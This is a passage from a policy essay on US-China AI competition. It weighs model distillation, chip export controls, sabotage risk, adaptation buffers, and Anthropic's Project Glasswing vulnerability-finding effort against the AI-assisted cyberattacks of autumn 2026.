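Leakage is also a harder problem for a coalition than for a country seeking dominance. A government that wants to overpower its rivals can keep its strongest system secret and not sell access to it. It would still lose some of its lead to distillation along the way, but it could cut off access before the decisive stage. A coalition has to share AI because access to AI is what it offers its members. Every new member brings more customers, resellers and data centres, and a Chinese developer can use any of them to collect outputs. Anthropic recommends both restricting access to models and exporting American AI as widely as possible, and these aims conflict.

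The coalition could reduce the conflict by sharing what AI produces, such as new medicines, instead of giving open access to its newest models. It could also give partners older models, or limit access to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But every restriction makes the offer less attractive, and the coalition most needs to win over the countries that could turn to China.

### How quickly a lead becomes power

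Both plans assume that better models soon make a country stronger. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), published in his newsletter ChinAI. He bases his argument on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten of them and found that they took a very long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics rather than in spectacular new weapons.

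Anthropic writes that a government could deploy a new model's military abilities "in weeks, not years". According to Ding, Anthropic supports this by citing a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the development time of some weapons to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in the drones used there.

Ding also rejects the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China shares technology, facilities and staff between its military and its industry much less efficiently than the United States does. This evidence makes Anthropic's second scenario, in which fast Chinese adoption makes up for slightly weaker models, less plausible.

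If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in models matters little, so a rival gains little by erasing it through distillation. How well each country puts AI to work over ten years or more would matter instead. No country could use its lead to achieve dominance, since rivals would have plenty of time to respond. A coalition might still form, but it would be based on long-term trade and investment and would not need to fix its terms by 2028. Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites a mathematical model of AI races in support.

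Some of Ding's criticism is mistaken. He mocks Amodei for supposedly moving his prediction of transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. But the 2028 paper describes a year in which such AI has already arrived, which is consistent with the earlier prediction.

The main objection to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, could speed up its own development and then help organisations to adopt it, so the history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide. Ding accepts that AI could differ in this way, but he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to reorganise their jobs around directing and checking AI agents. Ding argues that a whole economy or army would need far longer to make such changes. One reader objected in a comment that Ding had given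 the possibility of rapid self-improvement a single sentence and then dismissed it.

The reader has a point. The experiment records one small team's trouble with one generation of models, and better models may leave people less to fix. By September Amodei was reporting that AI had sped up its own development since the summer. But faster invention doesn't necessarily mean faster use. Even Amodei wrote in 2024 that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit AI's effects, however quickly it improved. An army with a brilliant drone design still has to build the drone and train people to use it.

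Hacking is the clearest exception, because it needs no new factories. In April 2026 the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding grants that this argument has some validity, but he isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Still, his historical evidence has little bearing on a technology that can be used on existing computers as soon as it is finished, so a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in cyberspace even if it hardly affected industrial strength.

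### Sabotage and war

If a lead does turn quickly into military power, rivals have good reason to fear it. Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on this point. For the sake of argument, they accept the view of advocates of dominance that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rational Chinese government would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons. In a war game they cite, the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

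They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, none of them promising. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it still expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety.

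*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals will answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace if governments made clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allowed some view of what went on inside them. Katzke and Futerman also think a country that tries to pull far ahead makes itself a target, but they prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence at all.

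Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a large programme. Bombing data centres would mean war between two nuclear powers over something that looks harmless. But they don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that its rival's AI was improving explosively. A race would also add to the danger around Taiwan.

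Aschenbrenner saw this problem. He expected enormous incentives to strike first, and he meant his offer to China partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer once American victory was clear, which is also when China would have the strongest reason to attack and the least time left to do so. China would also have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce after the United States had won. Rendall and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

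Anthropic believes a large lead would make the world safer. In its good scenario, American superiority deters aggression. It thinks a neck-and-neck race would be unstable and would push companies to release models without enough testing. A large lead could make the world safer if China regarded it as it regards America's larger nuclear arsenal, as a disadvantage it can live with. That's much less likely if China expects the lead to grow until resistance is impossible, and in Anthropic's good scenario the lead keeps growing.

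The coalition plan may threaten the Chinese Communist Party more than dominance would, even though China could eventually join. Aschenbrenner offered not to interfere in other countries' affairs, whereas Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to get uncensored information past autocratic governments, and that it would give dissidents powerful tools against them. In his January essay he wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Even someone who supports all of this can expect the Party to see the entente as a plan to remove it from power. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as the kind of language that would alarm China and Russia.

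Their argument also complicates the case for stopping leakage. They write that rivals can keep pace with an American project if spies can steal its results, and may attack it if spies can't. Katzke and Futerman were writing about stolen research and weights, but distillation has a similar effect as long as it keeps Chinese developers close behind. A government has less to fear when its companies are a few months behind than when the gap grows to two years after Washington has cut off both chips and model outputs. Leakage is a poor safeguard, because it gives a rival dangerous capabilities, and China would learn little about a secret military model by copying a commercial one. But a policy that stopped the leaks would raise the risk of sabotage, which Anthropic's two scenarios leave out.

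## How supporters of export controls answer the distillation objection

Export controls on chips are Washington's main tool for protecting its AI lead. China can't yet make enough advanced chips of its own, so withholding this input should keep the United States ahead. Distillation weakens the controls because a developer that can collect the outputs of models trained on advanced chips needs fewer of those chips itself. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions on the companies involved, concedes that the practice undercuts the controls "at the software layer".

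American companies spend billions of dollars on compute, partly to find out which examples and exercises improve a model. A rival that collects the model's answers skips much of that search. CNAS adds that the American model produces those answers on American machines, which leaves the Chinese developer's scarce chips free for other jobs.

A rival denied chips may also learn to manage with fewer. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress because engineers there were learning to get more out of limited hardware. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, calls the controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", since the gap narrowed over three years of tightening. It also cites OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where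 Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of the use of the top models in 2026. The OpenRouter figure is weak evidence about quality, because customers there care about price. But if the rest is right, the controls reduce US chip sales and make a competitor more efficient.

### A good, cheap Chinese model

Amodei gave an early answer in January 2025, when the argument was more about the low cost of DeepSeek's models than about copying. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on, and many people concluded that chips no longer mattered much. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important".

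His argument starts from the falling cost of AI. In an illustration from the essay, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), a new idea doubles the value of compute, so a developer can reach 40 percent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 percent for $50 million instead of $100 million. Developers keep finding such ideas and spend the savings on better models. Amodei told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that costs had been falling roughly fourfold a year, so somebody was bound to produce a model like V3 for about $6 million. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a House committee that DeepSeek's figure also left out the hundreds of experiments before the final training run, as well as later fine-tuning and inference.

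Supporters argue that efficiency gains don't cancel an advantage in chips. If a new idea doubles what every dollar of compute achieves, a company spending $100 million still gets ten times as much as a company spending $10 million. They also argue that skilled Chinese developers make the controls more important, because they could make good use of more chips. Amodei expected that AI that outperforms almost everyone at almost everything would require millions of chips. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he thought only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many.

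The argument works for improvements that everybody shares, but distillation mainly helps the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. If copying doubled what the poorer company could achieve with its $10 million and didn't help the richer one, the richer company's advantage would fall from ten to one to five to one. It would still be ahead, and copying would help less as the follower's model caught up. So Amodei's conclusion holds for distillation too, but the advantage in chips matters less than he implied.

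His argument is also hard to test, because a weak Chinese model would have suggested that the controls were working, and he took a strong one to mean that they mattered more than ever. He did make one testable prediction, telling Schneider that DeepSeek would need chips on a much larger scale to keep making models near the frontier. Chinese developers have stayed near the frontier since then, which would be evidence against his prediction if they did it without those chips.

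### The training that copying leaves out

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, answered the distillation objection in the Council's interview of 31 July 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He argued that copying lets a company skip only part of the training process. He doubts that the United States can fully stop the copying, so he would cut Chinese developers off from American compute to make the rest of the training, and running the finished model, as hard as possible.

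Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports the technical half of this answer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that distillation can't copy a whole model and mainly supplies training data, which is one ingredient of a model. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up, and warned against assuming that their progress rests only on theft.

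Even McGuire says that copying can replace "a significant percentage" of a very expensive process at almost no cost. According to CNAS, copied outputs can help with both pretraining and post-training. In post-training, the model imitates good solutions and then practises on hard problems, with a reward for each success (reinforcement learning). However, *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, and that a stronger model's outputs don't always improve a weaker one. CNAS has the better case on reinforcement learning, because a stronger model can grade the practice attempts, and Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude for grading.

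Even so, a developer has to train a model on the data it copies. For a given model, the computation this takes rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples for R1, whereas Toner describes pretraining collections of several trillion words. On those figures, training on the examples takes less than 0.5% of the computation that pretraining takes. A developer that copied all the examples would save the work of producing them but still need nearly all the chips for pretraining.

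Copying has grown since then. Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns works out to roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba for May to July would contain 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, enough to make up a large part of a pretraining dataset. The later exchanges may have been shorter, and Alibaba may have discarded much of the material. But distillation on this scale could do far more than refine a finished model.

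Nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation saves. CNAS explains that a clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. Analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. McGuire is right that a distiller still needs chips, but he can't say how many months a chip shortage delays it.

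### The compute needed to distil and to run a model

Anthropic argues that a chip shortage would hamper distillation because Chinese developers need "a minimum threshold of compute" to distil effectively. It gives no figure for the threshold. IAPS makes a similar point in its March memo, but cites Anthropic for it.

For small projects the threshold must be very low. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team needed only 10,750 examples and an open-weight model that Alibaba had already paid to pretrain. No plausible export control would stop a university from doing that. Many strong models are now free to download, so a developer that wants to add one particular skill can start from one of them.

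Anthropic's claim is much stronger for the largest campaigns. Training on a trillion copied tokens takes about as much computation as training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and a larger student model needs more computation per token. Tighter controls could therefore limit how much copied text a company trains on and how large a model it builds. They would do little to stop it from copying a narrow skill, and some narrow skills, such as finding software flaws, are among the most dangerous.

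Supporters also argue that a company needs chips for every answer its model gives, no matter how the model acquired its skills. This argument doesn't depend on how well distillation works, but it applies mainly to mass use, since a hacking unit needs far less computing than a national chatbot. Also, once a company publishes its model's weights, foreign customers can run the model on their own chips.

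### Chips and outputs as one problem

CNAS and IAPS treat distillation and access to compute as a single problem. CNAS wants to limit the compute that Chinese developers can use to train on copied outputs and to deploy the resulting models. In a follow-up memo, IAPS criticises the White House's April 2026 memorandum on distillation for ignoring the link between distillation and compute. It adds that a developer can rent American chips abroad for distillation and keep its chips at home for other work. DeepSeek's V4, released in preview the day after the memorandum, was reportedly trained on NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell chips, and IAPS thinks it probably relied on distillation too.

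Supporters also describe distillation as a replacement for chips. Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told senators in *Statement for the Record* that Chinese companies use it to "compensate for their deficit in compute". This is consistent with the claim that distillation is no use without compute. A stronger model's outputs replace the chips that a developer would have used to write training material and grade attempts, but the developer still needs chips to train on that material and to serve its customers.

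Suppose that a Chinese developer has 100,000 chips, and that copying lets it get twice as much out of each one. It then performs like a company with 200,000. If controls halve its supply, it performs like a company with 100,000, as it did before it began copying. Supporters point out that without the controls it would have twice as much effective computing power, while critics conclude that the controls achieved nothing because the developer is no worse off than before.

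The controls would achieve less if copying added a fixed amount to a developer's computing power instead of multiplying what each chip could do. Suppose a developer had 100,000 chips and copying was worth another 50,000, however many chips the developer owned. Halving its chip supply would then reduce its effective total from 150,000 to 100,000, a loss of a third instead of a half. The benefit of copying couldn't stay fixed as the supply approached zero, because a developer with no chips can't train on anything. But it might stay fixed through the first cuts in China's chip supply, and those cuts would then achieve less than policymakers expected.

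On either assumption, stopping the copying as well would leave the developer with 50,000, which is the best argument for closing both leaks. Chhabra was right to tell the senators to judge the controls by where the United States would be without them, but nobody can observe that outcome.

### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

These arguments depend on the controls keeping chips from Chinese developers, which they have often failed to do. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Just Security cites a senior US official who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

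Chinese companies can also get access to advanced chips legally. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models in South-East Asian data centres with chips they couldn't import. US law covered the sale of the chips but not their remote use, a gap that a November 2026 rule addresses. The Trump administration also loosened the controls in January 2026, when it stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of NVIDIA's H200 chip to China and began to consider them case by case. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell.

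Moonshot's Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model released in July 2026, may have involved both leaks. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking the chip rules by acquiring servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

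The public evidence is thin. Vincent Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios offered no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's outputs. AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for this. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style. This is suggestive, but a model can also learn Claude's name and style from text on the internet. McGuire is firmer about the chips than Kratsios was. He writes that the White House stated that Moonshot had trained K3 on the chips in Thailand, whereas Kratsios said "likely" and spoke of the company's models in general.

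If Kratsios is right on both counts, K3 supports the view that copying isn't enough, because Moonshot took the trouble to get banned chips as well. McGuire draws this conclusion, saying that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. But if Kratsios is right, the controls also failed to keep the chips away from a leading Chinese developer.

Evasion weakens McGuire's reply the most. The rest of the training still needs chips, but that doesn't protect a lead if the developer can get them. Amodei addressed smuggling when he told Schneider that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, and he thought DeepSeek had about 50,000 of various kinds. He estimated that a million would cost tens of billions of dollars, perhaps close to $100 billion, and a purchase that size is hard to hide. Even the huge Supermicro smuggling case involved servers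 worth only a few percent of his upper figure.

His answer doesn't work for rented chips, because a company that rents openly has nothing to hide. Amodei worried less about renting, since the United States could cut off access at once, though he accepted that the developer would keep any model it had already trained. A Chinese company that lost its foreign data centre would still have to find other chips to serve its customers, so control over rented chips gives Washington more lasting leverage over running models than over training them.

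The Substack essay *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* accuses Amodei of inconsistency for insisting that the controls haven't failed while relying on DeepSeek's alleged smuggling. The two claims are compatible, because a control can let thousands of chips through and still block a million. But supporters can blame any strong Chinese model on evasion, which makes it hard to tell whether the controls failed or were never fully applied.

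Better enforcement would help to settle whether the controls work. If Washington cut off Chinese developers' access to rented data centres and closed most of the smuggling routes, and they still kept pace for two years, the controls would have failed by their own standard. For now, there is some evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Anthropic cites Chinese executives who call the shortage of chips their main constraint, including one who described the effect of supplying controlled American chips as "huge, really huge". But Just Security describes a long contest in which every restriction produced a workaround, and a fair judgement of the policy has to count the workarounds it predictably leads to.

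### The costs of the controls

NVIDIA argues that China will build its own chips if it can't buy American ones, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House select committee on China, described a Chinese effort to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. Supporters answer that Beijing wanted this anyway. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) quotes Chinese five-year plans. The plan for 2021 to 2025 called for breakthroughs in chip design tools and key equipment, and it predates the main American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022. Anthropic adds that a Chinese cloud executive dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the effort.

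This shows that the controls didn't start China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they may still have sped it up. A Chinese company that could buy NVIDIA's chips freely had little reason to settle for Huawei's, and now it often has no choice. Amodei accepted in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered, because he expected the decisive period for AI to come between 2026 and 2030. So the controls may give America an advantage now but leave China with a stronger chip industry in the late 2030s, which is worthwhile only if he is right about the timing.

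Anthropic also replies to the claim that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. It argues that finding more efficient methods takes experiments, which require compute, so the side with more chips should find more of them. This is plausible over the long run, but a shortage may still make engineers look harder for savings, and Chan reports that Chinese companies are concentrating on this. When they publish what they find, American companies can use it too, which limits the damage to the American lead.

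The damage to cooperation is harder to estimate. China's government already sees the controls as an attempt to hold the country down, and it could retaliate. Just Security warns that sanctions over distillation might lead Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals, including heavy rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to refine. Anthropic believes talks on AI safety go best when the American lead is large, but it doesn't show that a government under growing restrictions becomes more willing to talk. Amodei told Schneider he was fairly sceptical about cooperation with China, but thought even agreements that made AI 10 percent safer would be worth having.

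Several advocates of the controls, including Amodei and Chhabra, sell the models they want to protect. NVIDIA has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell chips to China. McGuire, CNAS and IAPS don't sell models, but the two think tanks rely heavily on Anthropic's figures, so their support isn't fully independent. These interests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as the unstated compute threshold, and less for claims about how training works, which any engineer can check.

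### The objection that survives

Copying doesn't make chips irrelevant, because developers still need them to build the student model, train it on what they copy and answer their users. The reported smuggling suggests that Chinese companies know this. But copying probably does make it cheaper to stay close behind, so a given shortage of chips delays China by fewer months. Supporters can accept this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a mild version of the point, arguing that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

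This weaker objection is still a problem for strategies that need a long lead. A company that mostly copies can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, because it needs a stronger model to copy from. Chip controls might therefore keep China in second place while distillation keeps it only a few months behind. That would satisfy someone who only wants the United States to stay ahead, but it falls short of the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for. A lead that long also depends on stopping the copying, and McGuire doubts that the United States can fully do that.

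## The case for preparing defences instead of relying on a lead

If the United States can't stop rivals from copying its models, it can still use the months before the copies arrive. Some researchers would use that time to make society harder to attack. They expect dangerous capabilities to reach criminals and hostile states whatever the US government does, so they care less about who is ahead than about whether software makers, hospitals and power companies are ready.

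### Why restrictions wear out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) accepts that AI may soon help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people. She rejects Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's conclusion that governments must keep such AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

Her reason is the falling cost of AI, which Amodei also stressed in his defence of export controls. The best model costs more to train every year, but matching an older one gets much cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Distillation speeds up this fall, but better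 algorithms and chips would bring costs down without it.

Enforcing a policy aimed at the frontier means watching only a few companies, but enforcing one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, means watching more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium.

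### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". It begins when defenders can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with the capability, and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner thought the buffer for one biological threat had already begun by early 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known pathogens.

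Better forecasts lengthen a buffer by starting it earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Developers can also make the buffer last longer by keeping new models private or delaying the release of their weights. So Toner doesn't object to slowing the spread for a year or two. She also thinks export controls are a realistic way to limit who can build the largest computing clusters, though they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

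For cybersecurity, she suggests running a large programme to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive software with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field.

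Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar argument a year earlier, with a more systematic way of finding measures. They borrow climate policy's distinction between cutting emissions, which reduces warming itself, and building sea walls, which reduces the harm from whatever warming occurs. Most work on advanced AI resembles cutting emissions, because it tries to change what models can do or who can use them. "Adaptation", like building sea walls, assumes that a capability will spread and tries to interrupt the steps from harmful use to serious damage.

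| Type of measure | What it does | Examples for a cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Stops an attempted attack from succeeding | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | Limits the damage from a successful attack | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the electricity grid |

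In the paper, a society is resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Knowing the danger isn't enough, since governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood, and they won't have decades to respond to AI.

### What six months can buy

A six-month lead is a poor basis for dominance because the advantage disappears when the rival catches up. Defences prepared during that time can last longer. A flaw that a software company fixes in May is still fixed in November, even if every criminal has an equally good model by then.

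Repairs can also be quick. By convention, the details of a newly reported software flaw stay private for 90 days while the developer fixes it, or for about 45 days after a patch exists so that users can update. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that serious flaws take two weeks on average to patch. A developer that learns of a flaw on the first day of a six-month buffer could patch it in two weeks and give users 45 days to update, with about four months left.

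Other preparations vary in how long they would take. Firms that make DNA to order could plausibly tighten their checks for dangerous sequences within months, at least if they already screen orders. A hospital could rehearse working without its computers. A universal flu vaccine, which is also on Toner's list, would take far longer. A short lead is therefore most useful to a government that has already decided how to use it.

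The time defenders have to prepare depends on when attackers get access to a capable model, which the American lead over China doesn't measure. If a Chinese developer matched the best American model but kept its version private, Chinese state hackers might have the capability while ordinary criminals still waited. If an American company released such a model without good safeguards, attackers could use it right away, however far behind China was. Official tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills also matter because anyone can download that model.

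### Project Glasswing

Cybersecurity has provided the first large test. Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because it feared that the model could make large AI-driven attacks more likely, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The scheme, called Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start".

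Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got the most from Claude Mythos Preview. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in one release, and Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of those as serious. Another bug from the April effort was 20 years old.

Mythos accounts for only part of these results. Mozilla had already built a system around a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search the code, test each suspected bug and pass the real ones to engineers. Fixes had risen to 60 or 70 a month in February and March, before Glasswing began. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. Most serious bugs would not be enough on their own to break into Firefox, since an attacker normally has to combine several.

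In recent years, before Mythos existed, Mozilla changed its browser's design to block a whole class of attacks instead of fixing the vulnerabilities one at a time. Its logs show that Mythos repeatedly tried attacks of this kind and failed. Such defences don't require a lead in AI.

Few other projects have Mozilla's staff. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 apparent flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that about 90 percent were real and 62 percent were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

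The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches "weird" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism, saying that the 90-day period had barely begun and that some developers patch flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that the security system was overloaded.

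More time hasn't solved the problem. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 9 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) brought the count to a wider audience.

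The count of 217 fixes understates what Glasswing achieved, because it must leave out much of what partners did to their own software. Mozilla alone repaired more than 217 Mythos findings in a single release. Many of the 37,966 findings may also be minor or mistaken. But 15 recorded fixes in two months is very few, even if some others went unannounced. By August, the original 90-day excuse no longer covered anything Anthropic had reported in May.

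### Who was left out

Repairing flaws has replaced finding them as the slow part of the work, which shifts the burden to maintainers, many of them unpaid. Ulises Gascón writes in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that volunteers do most of the security work in the JavaScript ecosystem, which much of the web runs on. The OpenJS Foundation team that catalogues flaws in that software closed for almost three weeks from 17 September to let people rest, yet September was still its busiest month so far. A defence that depends on exhausted volunteers isn't strong, even though no emergency came up during the break.

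Glasswing also reached essential services late. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) admitted that the first group had poorly represented industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. About 200 organisations had access to the best defensive tools, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need it.

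The order made some sense, because when Apple or Cisco repairs a product, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals that have never heard of Glasswing. But the benefit depends on installation, and a water company that takes a year to update its equipment gains nothing from a patch being released in the first month.

Companies that own their code can move faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product for businesses, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that money and staff for repairs would have helped open-source software more than another 12,000 findings. Anthropic has formed a partnership to help maintainers deal with its reports and says it is moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them, but VulnCheck's count shows little effect by November.

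### The attacks of autumn 2026

For several months, defenders seemed to be ahead. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published in The Record on 22 September, reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October. As of 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of new flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

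Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Attackers were taking automated hacking tools that others had designed for testing defences and using them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

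The NCSC said that AI tools helped attackers find familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, faster and at lower cost (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change.

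This is a mixed result for Glasswing. Mythos Preview was good at finding obscure flaws, but most of the autumn attacks didn't need them. Patching may have removed the best targets, attackers may not yet have had models good enough to find such flaws, or they may have had no reason to try while easier ways in remained. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that Glasswing left undone much of the large, unglamorous work of helping ordinary organisations secure their systems, which was Toner's first suggestion.

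The threat was still growing in December. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reconsider their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC now wanted organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet and to install patches within hours.

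Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning models or restricting access will be enough. They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, which limits how fast AI can transform society.

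The autumn attacks support their first claim more than they justify taking comfort in the second. Slow organisations may delay AI's benefits, but they also leave old passwords and unpatched servers for attackers to find. Attackers can try a new tool without waiting for approval, while a hospital has to test an update before patients' lives depend on it. Kapoor and colleagues do not assume that institutions will cope unaided, and have founded a research organisation partly to work out how to reform them.

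### Where preparation may fail

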